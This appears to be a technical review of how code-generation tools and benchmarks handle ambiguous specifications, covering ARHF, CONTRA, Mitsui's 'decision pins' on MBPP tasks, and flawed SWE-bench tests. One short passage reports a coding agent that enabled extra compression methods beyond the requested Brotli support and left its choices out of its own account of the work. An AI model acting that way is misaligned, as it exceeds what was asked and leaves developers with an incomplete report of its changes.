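| Find the first vowel | "apple" gives "a" | Return the vowel that comes first in the alphabet, in lower case, or a hyphen if there is none | 89% |

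The examples reveal none of these details. In the second, for instance, the number 2 is at index 2, so the output could be the value or its position.

The students submitted about 14 probes of their own per problem. Those with better course grades were much more likely to probe before writing code. On the first problem, only 5.1% of students with an A grade submitted code without probing, compared with more than half of those who failed the course. Denny and colleagues caution that this doesn't show probing causes success, because motivated students may do more of both. The researchers also counted probes without checking whether they were informative, so thirty probes that all used a smaller than b would count as much as thirty varied ones.

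The high success rates don't mean that the students found every detail by probing. One Auckland student wrote of having forgotten to check "what if there is no evens". After a wrong submission, the system showed the first failed test, which often revealed a missing detail, and students could correct their code and resubmit it for a small penalty. In the contest, teams learned only how many tests their code passed, and only after a first attempt, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

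### ARHF: correcting one program with a person's answers

Students have to think of their own test inputs. *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks* (Nandan and Kumar, 2025) describes a tool, ARHF, that generates the inputs automatically and asks a person for the outputs.

1. A language model writes one candidate program from a short description and at least one example.
2. The model proposes inputs that might expose an ambiguity. CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool, analyses the candidate and adds inputs for edge cases.
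3. ARHF runs the candidate on every input and shows the outputs. The person accepts each output or rejects it and supplies the right one.
4. If the person rejected any outputs, the model receives the corrections and rewrites the program.
5. ARHF returns whichever of the two programs agrees with more of the answers.

Suppose the request is to find the index of the smallest digit in a string, and the candidate returns −1 if there are no digits. An author who wants the length of the string in that case would correct the output for the empty string to 0 and the output for "abcde" to 5. The model then has to infer the rule from these two corrections.

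TiCoder chooses its questions by comparing many candidates. ARHF has only one candidate and shows the person every input it generates, so some of those inputs may not separate any interpretations.

To measure how useful the inputs are, Nandan and Kumar start with a list of reasonable interpretations $\mathcal{I}$ and choose one of them, $X$, as the target. *Input Ambiguity Resolution* (IAR) is the share of the other interpretations that differ from the target on at least one input in the generated set $T$:

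$$\mathrm{IAR}=\frac{\bigl|\{Y\in\mathcal{I}\setminus\{X\}:\ \exists x\in T,\ Y(x)\neq X(x)\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal{I}|-1}.$$

*Code Ambiguity Resolution* (CAR) is the share of the other interpretations that the final program does not implement. Pass@1 here is the estimated chance that the final program is equivalent to the target. The researchers judged equivalence by reading the code.

They tested ARHF with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on three tasks of their own and on adapted versions of the Auckland problems. For their own tasks, they used each interpretation as the target 25 times. For the Auckland problems, they ran ARHF 100 times with the course's interpretation as the target.

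| Task | Interpretations | IAR | CAR | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of the smallest digit | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum frequency | 3 | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Count the digits | 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Count the integers between a and b | 16 | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |
| Smallest even value | 16 | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| First vowel | 16 | 94% | 91% | 0% |

CAR is a poor guide to success when the list of interpretations is long. With sixteen, a program that implements one of the fifteen wrong interpretations still avoids the other fourteen, so it scores 93%. If all sixteen behave differently, no program can implement two of them, so CAR cannot fall below 93%. The reported scores are 88% and 91%, so either some of the interpretations behave the same or the researchers counted in another way. For these reasons, pass@1 deserves more weight.

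The study also doesn't measure how well people answer, since the target interpretation was fixed in advance. Nandan and Kumar list testing with students as future work.

### Two ways to fail

For "first vowel", the intended interpretation is the vowel that comes first in the alphabet. The most similar alternative is the vowel that comes first in the string. The two interpretations differ on "pear", where the intended output is "a" and the alternative gives "e". They agree on "apple", "banana" and "sky", and even on "aeiou", which looks like a thorough test.

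ARHF's inputs separated the target interpretation from the alternative based on position in only 12 of 100 runs. They separated the other fourteen unwanted interpretations from the target in every run. The average of 94% doesn't show how often the inputs failed on the position-based alternative, because it covers all 1,500 pairs of a run and an unwanted interpretation, and only 88 of those were failures.

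Symbolic execution probably didn't help because it explores the candidate's branches. A program that scans a string from left to right checks whether each character is a vowel but never compares one vowel with another, so inputs that cover all its branches needn't include a string like "pear". With a second candidate that used alphabetical order, a search could have looked for inputs on which the two programs give different outputs.

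The final program used position in the string, the wrong interpretation, in 95% of runs. The test inputs failed to separate the two interpretations in only 88% of runs, so in at least seven runs the model kept using position even though an answer had contradicted it.

"Count the digits" is a clearer case of this. It can mean counting every digit, which gives 3 for 122, or counting only distinct digits, which gives 2. The test inputs distinguished the two interpretations in every run. But when the target was to count distinct digits, all 25 final programs counted every digit.

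This failure is easier to fix. ARHF runs the final program on the inputs the person has answered, so it can detect that the program still gives wrong outputs. It could then try again, but the researchers allowed only one correction. It could also warn the person, or discard the program as TiCoder would. A current model would probably follow such simple corrections anyway. A better model might still fail on "first vowel", because the answers can't show which order the author wants if nobody asks about a string like "pear".

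### Sixteen interpretations, one question

Four independent yes-or-no choices produce $2^4 = 16$ interpretations. Telling them apart can take four yes-or-no questions, but one question can be enough if its answer is a number.

As an illustration, suppose someone imports a list from a spreadsheet and asks a program to "count the integers between a and b". Four choices concern which elements count:

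- whether a number equal to a counts
- whether a number equal to b counts
- whether a whole number stored as a decimal, such as 5.0, counts
- whether a number stored as text, such as "5", counts.

A list with one contested element of each kind separates these interpretations poorly, because the output shows only how many kinds are counted. Six of the sixteen interpretations return 2. If all sixteen are equally likely, the output provides about 2 of a possible 4 bits of information.

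It is better to include a different number of each kind. Let a = 3 and b = 9, and use a list with one 3, two 9s, four copies of 5.0 and eight copies of "5". Let each $c$ be 1 if that kind counts and 0 if it doesn't. The output is then

$$c_a + 2c_b + 4c_{\text{decimal}} + 8c_{\text{text}}.$$

Every whole number from 0 to 15 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of different numbers from 1, 2, 4 and 8, so each interpretation gives a different output. For example, if the author answers 5, which is 1 + 4, then numbers equal to *a* and whole numbers stored as decimals count, and the other two kinds don't.

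One question may be no easier to answer than four, because the author has to count elements in a list of fifteen and could miscount. Answering 6 instead of 5, for example, would mean that numbers equal to b count and numbers equal to a don't, when the author meant the opposite. The list also roughly doubles in length with each additional choice, so ten choices would require 1,023 elements. Four one-element lists are probably better for a person, while the long list suits an oracle that doesn't make mistakes, such as a reference program.

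### What to do when a is larger than b

The trick works because each choice adds its own amount to the total. Some choices don't, such as what to do when a is larger than b. If a is 9 and b is 3, one program might swap them and count as usual, while another returns 0 because no number is both above 9 and below 3. Combining this choice with the four above makes 32 interpretations.

No single input can separate all 32 interpretations. If a is smaller than b, swapping and not swapping give the same output for any list. If a is larger than b, the sixteen interpretations that don't swap all return 0. Two inputs are enough: the list of fifteen elements with a = 3 and b = 9, and the list [5] with a = 9 and b = 3. On the second input, the program returns 1 if it swaps a and b and 0 if it doesn't.

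The answer to one question can also raise another. Suppose the author wants the program to count numbers equal to a but not numbers equal to b, and to swap the two when a is larger. After a swap, the included end could be either the original a, which is now the upper end, or the lower end. This question doesn't arise if the author never swaps or treats both ends alike, so the interpretations form a tree, and not every combination of answers makes sense.

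### What makes an interpretation reasonable

All these calculations start from a list of interpretations, and researchers have used at least four criteria to decide what belongs on it.

The simplest way to choose the ambiguities is to rely on an expert's judgement, as Nandan and Kumar did. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) takes the same approach in a working tool for particle physics. Experts specify the ambiguities that affect the code, such as whether a condition applies to selected objects or to all the objects in an event, and the tool asks users only about these. This avoids many pointless questions, but the tool misses any ambiguity the experts didn't think of.

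A different approach is to accept whatever models or programmers produce. Pawagi and Kumar (2023), in *GuardRails*, had GitHub Copilot write several versions of a function and made more by changing small parts of the code. Their tool then looked for inputs on which any two versions differed. For "return the first non-zero value", some versions stopped with an error on an empty list while another returned 0.0. They compared the tool's inputs with their own list of ambiguous kinds of input for 15 functions. In the best of five runs, and with the most detailed descriptions, the tool found an average of 93% of the kinds listed.

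For simple functions, the differences between programs can cover most of what an expert would list. But a small change to the code usually creates a bug rather than an interpretation that anyone holds. One of the tool's best finds, the question of whether nan ("not a number") should count as a non-zero value, was an accident. The tool reported a difference on a list containing only nan, but both programs in the published example return nan on this list. The comparison treated the outputs as different because nan never counts as equal to itself.

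A reasonable interpretation must be consistent with the text and its examples, but consistency alone is far too weak a test. One task in *DevIntent* (2026) is to produce a sorted copy of a list. The hidden rule sorts in ascending order if the first and last elements have an odd sum and in descending order otherwise. No competent reader would think of this rule, yet it contradicts nothing in the request and fits a visible test that sorts [2,4,3,0,1,5] in ascending order.

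Established conventions, such as the options in pandas, are usually better evidence. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) rejected some draft tasks because one of their two conventions had no basis in practice. However, conventions differ between communities. Returning −(n+1) looks arbitrary to a Python programmer, but Java's standard binary search returns this when the value sought is larger than all n elements.

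The request for the index of the smallest digit shows how the criteria can conflict. Its full text is "Find the index of the smallest digit ('0' to '9') in s", with the example that "2025" gives 1. Nandan and Kumar show a Copilot program that makes three assumptions, two of which they consider reasonable. The table also lists returning the length of the string, which they consider reasonable too.

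| Assumption | Expert's judgement | In Copilot's program | Fits the text and example | Has a precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return −1 if there are no digits | Reasonable | Yes | Yes | Yes, Python's string search |
| Return the string's length if there are no digits | Reasonable | No | Yes | Yes, C++ searches return the end position |
| Return the first index if the smallest digit is repeated | Reasonable | Yes | Yes | Yes, most search functions |
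| Every character is a digit | Unreasonable | Yes | The example, but probably not the text | No |

If we judged what was reasonable by Copilot's program, we would admit the last assumption and leave out the string's length. The example doesn't exclude that assumption, since "2025" contains only digits. The best argument against it is that the author specified which characters are digits, which would be odd if the string could contain nothing else. A program that relied on this assumption and looked for the smallest character would return 1 for "7 3", because a space sorts before any digit, although the smallest digit is at index 2.

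The assumption could still be a valid precondition. If the strings are always numeric codes, the program will never receive "7 3". Only someone who knows where the data comes from can confirm this, so a tool should ask them before using such an input to reject a program.

### Who decides, and by how much

It is easy to confuse deciding which output is right with deciding which interpretations are worth asking about. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) distinguishes seven sources of authority on the right output. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a method state which source settles a disagreement, and that it not treat agreement between models as the truth. When the aim is to build what somebody wants, that person decides which output is right, even if everyone else finds the choice strange.

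The specification's author is less useful for deciding which interpretations to ask about, since people rarely notice that their own words have a second meaning. Experts, models and existing software can all suggest alternatives. If a tool is going to ask the author anyway, the list should be generous, because an unlikely interpretation adds at most an unnecessary question, while a missing one can lead to the wrong program. The list should be short when a setter accepts only one interpretation and marks people down for choosing another. At the contest, the organizers demonstrated a palindrome checker that ignores spaces and capital letters, and told students that a client could reasonably want this and forget to mention it. That is a good enough reason to ask the client, but it's a much harsher standard for judging code written by somebody who had no chance to ask.

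Reasonableness also comes in degrees. Most people would probably take "first vowel" to mean the first one in the string, and far fewer would think of alphabetical order. IAR ignores this by giving every alternative the same weight. Suppose instead that position in the string has half of the total weight among the fifteen alternatives. ARHF separated it from the target in 12% of runs and the rest in all of them, so the weighted score would be

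$$0.5\times 12\% + 0.5\times 100\% = 56\%,$$

compared with an unweighted 94%. The lower figure is a better description of a tool that missed the most likely misunderstanding. Such weights could come from a survey of how programmers interpret the request. The share of a model's samples that follow each interpretation is a cheaper but less reliable estimate.

ARHF's two worst failures involved unusual targets, alphabetical order and counting only different digits. These failures matter because the questions are most useful to authors who want something less common. An author who wants the usual interpretation will often get the right program without any questions.

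### When the list leaves out what the author wants

IAR depends entirely on the list. Inputs can separate every listed interpretation and score 100% even if the author wants something else.

The question with fifteen elements is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose the author counts numbers equal to a or b, ignores decimals and text, and counts repeated values only once. None of the sixteen interpretations removes repeats. The list contains one 3 (a) and two 9s (b), so the author answers 2, and a tool would conclude that numbers equal to b count and numbers equal to a don't. The tool couldn't detect the mistake, because each answer from 0 to 15 matches exactly one interpretation. That property lets a single answer identify an interpretation, but it also means that no answer can show that the author's interpretation is missing.

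An input on which all the listed interpretations agree can reveal that the author meant something else. With a = 3 and b = 9, all sixteen return 2 for [5,5], while this author would answer 1. A search for distinguishing inputs would skip [5,5], and it is hard to know which such input to try, since [5,6] gives 2 under all seventeen interpretations. Asking about a few ordinary inputs after the choice seems settled takes little effort, but it works only if one of them happens to involve the detail that everybody overlooked.

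## Building two implementations to contrast one open decision

Experts can overlook an ambiguity, and all of a model's samples may follow the same interpretation, so Mitsui tries to create disagreement on purpose. A model lists the points that a request leaves open and, for each one, writes two programs that should differ only on that point. If the programs give different results on some input, a person chooses between the results, and the choice becomes a permanent record.

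### From an open point to a stored answer

One example is a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The request doesn't specify what the function should do if the radius is negative.

1. The model lists the open points by name. One of them is whether a negative radius should cause an error or go into the formula like any other number.
2. For this point, the model writes two throwaway programs, one for each answer, and proposes an input.
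3. The tool runs both programs on the input. For a radius of 3.5, both return about 179.6, so the tool rejects that input and tries again. For a radius of −2, one program stops with an error and the other returns −33.51, so the tool keeps it.
4. A person sees the two results and picks one.
5. The tool stores the point, the input and the chosen result.

Mitsui calls this record a *decision pin*,

$$p = (d, x, v),$$

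where $d$ is the open point in words, $x$ is the input and $v$ is the chosen result. Here, $d$ is the treatment of a negative radius, $x$ is `volume_sphere(-2)` and $v$ is an error. The pin can go into the prompt when a model writes the real function, and it can then serve as a test of that function.

Step 3 is necessary because a model can correctly identify an open decision and still propose an input that doesn't settle it. For example, a function that finds the smallest number in a list might first sort the list in place, which changes the caller's data. To check for this, models proposed calling `smallest_num([3,1,2])`, which returns 1 whether or not the function sorts the list. A useful test has to check whether the list is still `[3,1,2]` after the call or has become `[1,2,3]`.

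Many teams write example tests before the code, but they usually pick examples that seem typical or important. A typical sphere has a positive radius, so a test that uses one passes under both interpretations. TiCoder chooses tests that separate programs, but it depends on differences that happen to occur among samples and doesn't record which open point a test settles. Mitsui did not run the two methods against each other.

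### Forty tasks with one known ambiguity

To measure how well this works, Mitsui needed requests with a known ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted one task from each of 125 MBPP problems. Each draft had a request that left one decision open, two reference programs meant to differ only in that decision, a *probe* (an input on which the programs should differ), and at least three inputs on which they should agree. A script can use these to check whether a method has found the ambiguity, without a model as judge.

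| Reason for removing drafts | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined to create an open decision | 47 | 78 |
| The references differed on inputs where they should agree | 10 | 68 |
| The references agreed on the probe | 4 | 64 |
| The decision or an interpretation was contrived or contradictory | 10 | 54 |
| The probe broke a stated precondition | 4 | 50 |
| The request already settled the decision | 4 | 46 |
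| The request pointed out the decision | 3 | 43 |
| Later inspection found a defect | 3 | 40 |

Of the ten contrived or contradictory drafts, two included an "interpretation" that was just a bug, such as passing a fraction to a Python function that accepts only whole numbers. Four described the decision or an interpretation in self-contradictory terms. Two relied on conventions that nobody follows, such as returning 1 when there is nothing to join together, where a programmer would expect an empty string or 0. One named a decision that its two interpretations didn't address, and one depended on the order of recursive calls, which was visible only through an extra global variable.

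A language model did the first review of the 64 drafts that passed the automatic checks, and Mitsui then confirmed these ten rejections individually. This protects against wrongly rejecting a good draft, but a bad draft that the model accepted could have stayed in.

The last three removals came after the first experiments. For eight tasks, a program written without guidance had matched neither reference. Mitsui repaired five, where a reference differed from the program in something unrelated to the decision, and removed the other three, where ordinary programs did something that neither reference covered. So even two programs written specifically to represent an ambiguity can leave out what programmers would actually do.

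### Test suites that never touch the decision

Mitsui had three models write five test suites for each task, 600 in total. In 42.7% of the suites, no test passed on one reference and failed on the other. The rate ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model. For the sphere, such a suite might test several positive radii but no negative ones.

The other suites contained a test that separates the references, but the test's expected output came from a model. If the author wants the other interpretation, the test will reject the correct program. The 57.3% therefore includes every suite that tested the decision, even if its expected output is not what the author would want.

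When a model reviewed the request, tests and finished code for ten tasks, it named the open decision in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the request for ambiguities instead, it named the decision in all 30. But a typical review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that decision, so a person would still have to work out which of the seven mattered.

### How often the procedure finds the intended decision

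Mitsui tried the procedure with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When the models only listed open points with an example input for each, one model produced an input that separated the references for 77.5% of the tasks, and the other did so for 90%. Writing and running the two throwaway programs raised both rates to 92.5%, a gain of six tasks for the model that started at 77.5% but only one for the other.

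| Result, out of 40 tasks | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some input separates the references | 37 | 37 |
| The stored input still separates them if all errors count as the same result | 35 | 36 |
| It separates them because of the intended decision | 34 | 36 |

The 85% and 90% in the last row are the better measures of success. Both models got no credit for the task about the smallest number because their input made both references stop with errors, though of different types. The input had passed the models' own check because their throwaway programs differed on it. Claude Sonnet 5 got no credit for another task because the experiment failed to save the input, and for a third because the references differed for the wrong reason.

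These rates also don't show how many questions a person would have to answer. Only 37% to 40% of the points that passed the check concerned the decision Mitsui had built into the task. Some of the rest may be real ambiguities that the specification's author would want to settle, but Mitsui did not measure how many.

### Three tasks that misled the tests

A pin always accepts one reference program and rejects the other, because Mitsui kept only pins that do. A harder test is whether it classifies new programs correctly. The two models wrote ten programs for each task with no guidance about the decision. Mitsui classified 703 of them twice, once by their output on the benchmark's probe and once by their output on the pin's input. Each time, a program counted as following the reference whose output it matched, or as following neither if it matched neither.

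The two classifications agreed for 96.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's programs and 97.2% of GPT-5.5's. Classifications that agree can still be wrong, because both inputs can lead to the same mistake. Mitsui read the code of the 24 programs whose classifications disagreed, all of which came from three tasks.

| Task | Programs | Benchmark's probe | Pin's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| mbpp/36, a digit of a fraction | 10 | Right | Wrong |
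| mbpp/56, a number and its reverse | 10 | Wrong | Right |
| mbpp/5, covering a board with dominoes | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

**An input can separate two programs for a reason unrelated to the open decision.** Task mbpp/36 is to find a given digit of a fraction after the decimal point, and the open decision is whether to count from 1 or from 0. For 1/4, which is 0.25, digit number 1 is 2 if we count from 1 and 5 if we count from 0. But Claude Sonnet 5's pin used digit number 1 of 5/3, which is 1.666..., so the right answer is 6 either way.

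The references still differed, because one of them returned 16 for 5/3. GeeksforGeeks' *Find the Nth digit in the proper fraction of two numbers* describes an algorithm that makes this mistake because it multiplies the numerator by 10 and divides by the denominator, and 50 divided by 3 is 16 with a remainder. The method is correct for proper fractions, whose numerator is smaller than the denominator.

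All ten programs correctly returned 6. That matched the reference for the other interpretation, so the pin misclassified them all. A person choosing between 16 and 6 might have noticed that 16 is not a digit, but nobody chose by hand in this experiment.

**A third interpretation can coincide with one of the two.** Task mbpp/56 asks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. For example, 73 is, because 2 × 37 − 1 = 73. The open decision is how to handle negative numbers. The original solution, in GitVerse's *sanitized mbpp*, treats the reverse of every negative number as 0 because its digit-reversing loop never runs for them. Ten programs by GPT-5.5 instead reversed the digits and kept the minus sign.

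| Input | Original solution | Reverse the digits and keep the sign |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | False | False |
| −1 | True | False |

One of the references apparently behaves like the original solution. The probe used −9, where the ten programs behave the same as that reference, so it classified them as following it. The pin used −1 and correctly matched them to neither reference. An input can reveal a third interpretation only if it separates that interpretation from both of the others.

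**A crash can be mistaken for a decision.** Task mbpp/5, which also appears in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, asks for the number of ways to cover a 3 by n board with dominoes. A 3 by 2 board, for example, has three solutions. If n is odd, the board has an odd number of squares, and dominoes can't cover it because each one takes up two. Many programs therefore return 0 immediately for odd n.

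The open decision is whether a negative n should give 0 or an error. Four of Claude Sonnet 5's programs did nothing special with negative numbers. They returned 0 on the probe, −3, because it is odd, but crashed on the pin's input, −2. A crash like this can happen if a program makes a list with n + 1 entries, gets an empty list, and then tries to write to its first entry. Since all errors counted as the same result, these accidental crashes on the pin counted as decisions to reject negative numbers.

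A second input would have exposed the problem in all three tasks. A program that deliberately rejects negative numbers stops with an error on both −2 and −3, while these four stop only on −2. The inputs −9 and −1 together reveal the third interpretation of the reversal task, and 1/4 tests the counting rule that 5/3 could not test.

In practice, a tool only has to check whether a program matches the stored answer. Mitsui assigned an answer to 36 of the tasks, which covered 633 of the programs. The pin and the probe gave different verdicts on 14 of these programs. The pin wrongly rejected ten that computed the digit of 5/3 correctly and wrongly accepted four that crashed.

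### Three programs for each answer

Writing several programs for each answer is a simple way to reduce the effect of a single bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to decide which questions to ask a user. A model lists open questions, each with two plausible answers, and removes questions that are irrelevant or already settled by the request. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and at least seven inputs valid under both answers.

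An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs return it. If $o_A(x)$ and $o_B(x)$ are the stable outputs for the two answers, the tool keeps the question only if

$$\exists x:\quad o_A(x) \neq o_B(x),$$

with both outputs defined. If one of three programs returned 16 for the digit of 5/3, the other two could outvote it. Voting doesn't help if two programs share the same fault, and it can't reveal a third answer that the model didn't list.

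Fang and colleagues tested their method, CONTRA, on 419 programming problems with details removed and 80 complete ones. GPT-4o compared the questions each method asked with a list of those that should be asked. Averaged over four models, 45% of CONTRA's questions matched the list, and together they covered 38% of it. For ClarifyGPT, the figures were 17% and 28%. A sensible question that wasn't on the list counted as unnecessary.

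Running the programs filtered out some bad questions, but it also removed some good ones. When the researchers skipped this step for GPT-5-mini, the share of questions that matched fell from 36% to 28%, but the share of the list covered rose from 35% to 39%. For the good questions that were removed, the model may have written programs that failed to express the difference, or chosen inputs that didn't expose it.

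The better questions hardly improved the final code. With GPT-5.5, pass@1 was 64.6% for CONTRA and 64.0% for ClarifyGPT, a difference too small to show that CONTRA is better.

### What one recorded answer leaves open

A pin for the sphere at radius −2 settles what should happen only at that radius, not at 0 or, strictly speaking, even at −3. People would naturally extend the answer to every negative radius, but a test at −2 can't check that the program does.

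Mitsui tested whether models extend a recorded answer to other inputs. The recorded answer had to differ from what the model would do without guidance, since otherwise a match would not show that the model had used it. Ten tasks for Claude Sonnet 5 and eleven for GPT-5.5 met this condition. When the prompt included the pin (an input and its recorded answer), all 210 generated programs gave the recorded answer on that input, with or without eleven unrelated rules in the prompt. This is unsurprising, because the prompt contained both the input and the answer.

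Testing on an input that wasn't in the prompt is more informative. Mitsui compared pins with two kinds of plain-language rule. A general rule might require an error for invalid input, while an explicit rule specifies the case, such as "if the lengths differ, raise ValueError". A task counted as a success if at least three of five programs followed the recorded decision.

| Guidance in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
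|---|---|---|
| General rule | 8 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Explicit rule | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Pin | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |

Mitsui had decided in advance to claim an advantage for pins only if they beat the general rule on both models, but they did not. Pins also guided the models no better than the explicit rule did. Nearly every attempt succeeded, so these few tasks can't rule out a small difference. The case for storing an input therefore rests on its use as a test, since someone would still have to turn a rule in ordinary language into a test.

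The general rule failed when its scope was unclear. One function checks whether a list of colours follows the same pattern as a list of letters, as red, green, green does with a, b, b. It was unclear whether lists of different lengths were invalid input or simply didn't match. In most runs, Claude Sonnet 5 returned False instead of raising an error. False is also the expected result in the original MBPP tests, as GitVerse's copy shows, so this interpretation is reasonable and possibly one the model memorized in training.

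### When one rule overturns another

A rule with an unclear scope can also apply too widely. One task computes the nth octagonal number with the formula

$$n(3n-2).$$

The recorded decision was to preserve the numeric type of the input, so 3.5 should give 29.75. Both models wrote a function that returned 29.75 when the prompt included a rule about this, but when it included all twelve of Mitsui's rules, their functions accepted only whole numbers and stopped with an error on 3.5.

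One of the twelve rules required an error for invalid input, including "type violations". Both models treated 3.5 as a violation. Removing this rule restored 29.75, while removing any of the ten unrelated rules did not. The two rules conflict only if fractions count as invalid.

The models' choice is easy to defend, since "the nth octagonal number" usually means that n is a whole number. An author who wanted the formula to work for fractions would need to say so. But the two rules were written separately, and nobody saw their combined effect until someone ran the function on 3.5.

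Mitsui also asked the models to look for conflicts by reading the rules, but neither noticed this one in five attempts. Rerunning the stored input revealed it immediately, because the output changed from 29.75 to an error. In this experiment the pin was only a test, and the prompt stated the decision as a rule in words. Whether the decision would have survived if the prompt had contained the pin is unknown.

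We also can't tell how common such conflicts are. Mitsui tried to produce more of them, partly by writing rules that opposed the recorded decisions. Two of these experiments damaged 3 of 51 combinations of task and model, and a third damaged none of 19. That is too few damaged combinations to test whether rerunning every stored pin after each new decision is worthwhile. Because the tasks share no code, we also can't tell from them what happens when many decisions affect the same program.

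### From small functions to shared code

All of Mitsui's results come from one researcher's study of 40 small functions, which relied mostly on two models. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted the tasks and was also one of the models tested, so the benchmark contains ambiguities that a current model can recognize. The success rate may be lower than 92.5% on ambiguities that models tend to overlook.

Mitsui also made some choices after seeing results. One was to treat all errors as the same, which raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5's general rules on the pins' own inputs from 7 of 10 to 9 of 10. This was sensible for decisions about whether to raise an error, but it also let an accidental crash count as a deliberate rejection. Mitsui reports the figures before and after the change and left the faulty reference for mbpp/36 in the results, which makes the effect of these choices easier to judge.

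Reusing a pin for a different function remains untested. For example, MBPP also has a task to compute the surface area of a sphere. An author who wants an error for a negative radius when computing the volume would probably want one here too, but the stored test calls `volume_sphere`, so it can't check the new function without changes. The mistake is also harder to notice here, because a radius of −2 gives a positive area, about 50.27, but a negative volume. Mitsui supplied the relevant pin directly in the experiments, so the results don't show whether a tool could recognize that the decision applies.

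The study also didn't measure how long people take to make these choices, how often they choose wrongly, or whether the stored pins save work later. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* proposes comparing the number of alternative behaviours a test eliminates with the effort needed to find its expected result. Making this comparison for pins would require real authors and a project in which the same decisions come up repeatedly.

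Some tools look for open decisions after a model has written the code. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) lists the assumptions in a generated program and lets a developer change them. In one example, a developer changes the method for scrambling stored data from MD5 to bcrypt, and the tool rewrites only the affected code. Such a tool can identify choices that nobody thought of beforehand, because the code already contains them.

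Fang and colleagues built a similar plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tried it on 40 changes to single functions in six real Python projects. Of the 262 reported decisions, 116 came from a separate review of the request and the code, and none of those 116 were in the agent's own account of its work. In a demonstration, the agent received the request "Add Brotli decoding support". Its code added Brotli, a way of compressing web data, but also enabled any other compression methods that an underlying library supported. The plugin wrote a test that passed on this code and failed on a version that added only Brotli.

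Unlike a pin, this test takes its expected result from code that the agent has already written, so it documents the agent's choice until a developer confirms it. If the developer wanted only Brotli, keeping the test would protect the wrong behaviour. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that, on MBPP, tests that models wrote from the task description detected more faults than tests they wrote from the code, even when the description was incomplete. The study measured faults rather than open decisions, but it supports settling the expected result before a finished program can influence it.

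## Benchmark tests that accept only one interpretation

A benchmark's hidden tests can also contain inputs that separate two reasonable interpretations, but the model is not told that there is a choice. A program that follows the interpretation the tests don't accept fails and is counted as an error. MBPP/294, where the tests expect the largest integer, is a small example. Reviewers have found many larger examples in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether models can fix problems in real software.

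Each SWE-bench task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that were not given to the model. Some fail on the old code and pass after the project's own fix, while the rest check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote the first kind to confirm their own fix, so these tests can depend on details that other correct fixes don't share.

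### A date that is too large

Django, a toolkit for building websites, has a form element for choosing a year, month and day. According to issue django-16667, the element crashes if someone submits an extremely large number for any of the three. The issue doesn't specify what the element should return instead.

One reasonable fix is to return the submitted values, as the element already does for other invalid dates, but the project's developers chose to return "0-0-0".

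| Submitted date | Return the submitted values | The developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| 31 February 2024 | 2024-2-31 | 2024-2-31 |
| 1 January 99999999999999 | 99999999999999-1-1 | 0-0-0 |

The hidden test submits an oversized date and accepts only "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) use this issue in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* to show how a test can reject a patch that stops the reported crash. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also discusses the issue, and grades patches against a list of criteria instead of running the tests. Under those criteria, the first fix gets credit for handling the crash.

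An interactive tool could have shown the author both outputs for the oversized date and recorded the choice. In the benchmark, the developers made that choice years earlier, so a model can match it only by guessing or by having memorized it during training.

### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a large attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task and rated two problems from 0 to 3: whether the issue was underspecified, and whether the new tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the problem was severe.

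OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings and dropped a task if either problem was rated 2 or higher, or if a developer reported another major flaw. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

One bad task, scikit-learn-14520, came from a user who noticed that a function ignored its `copy` option and wondered whether they had missed something. To pass, a patch must warn that the option is deprecated, using the exact words the developers settled on in a later discussion. Even a model that guessed a warning was wanted would almost certainly word it differently.

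The worst-of-three rule makes the reported shares higher than a typical reviewer would report. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would eliminate about 27% of sound tasks. OpenAI accepted losing some sound tasks to be more confident in those that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the improvement wasn't only due to an easier mix of tasks.

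### What the audits of 2026 found

The review still missed many problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task didn't describe. The developers' fix for sympy-18199 solved three separate issues, but the task describes only one of them.

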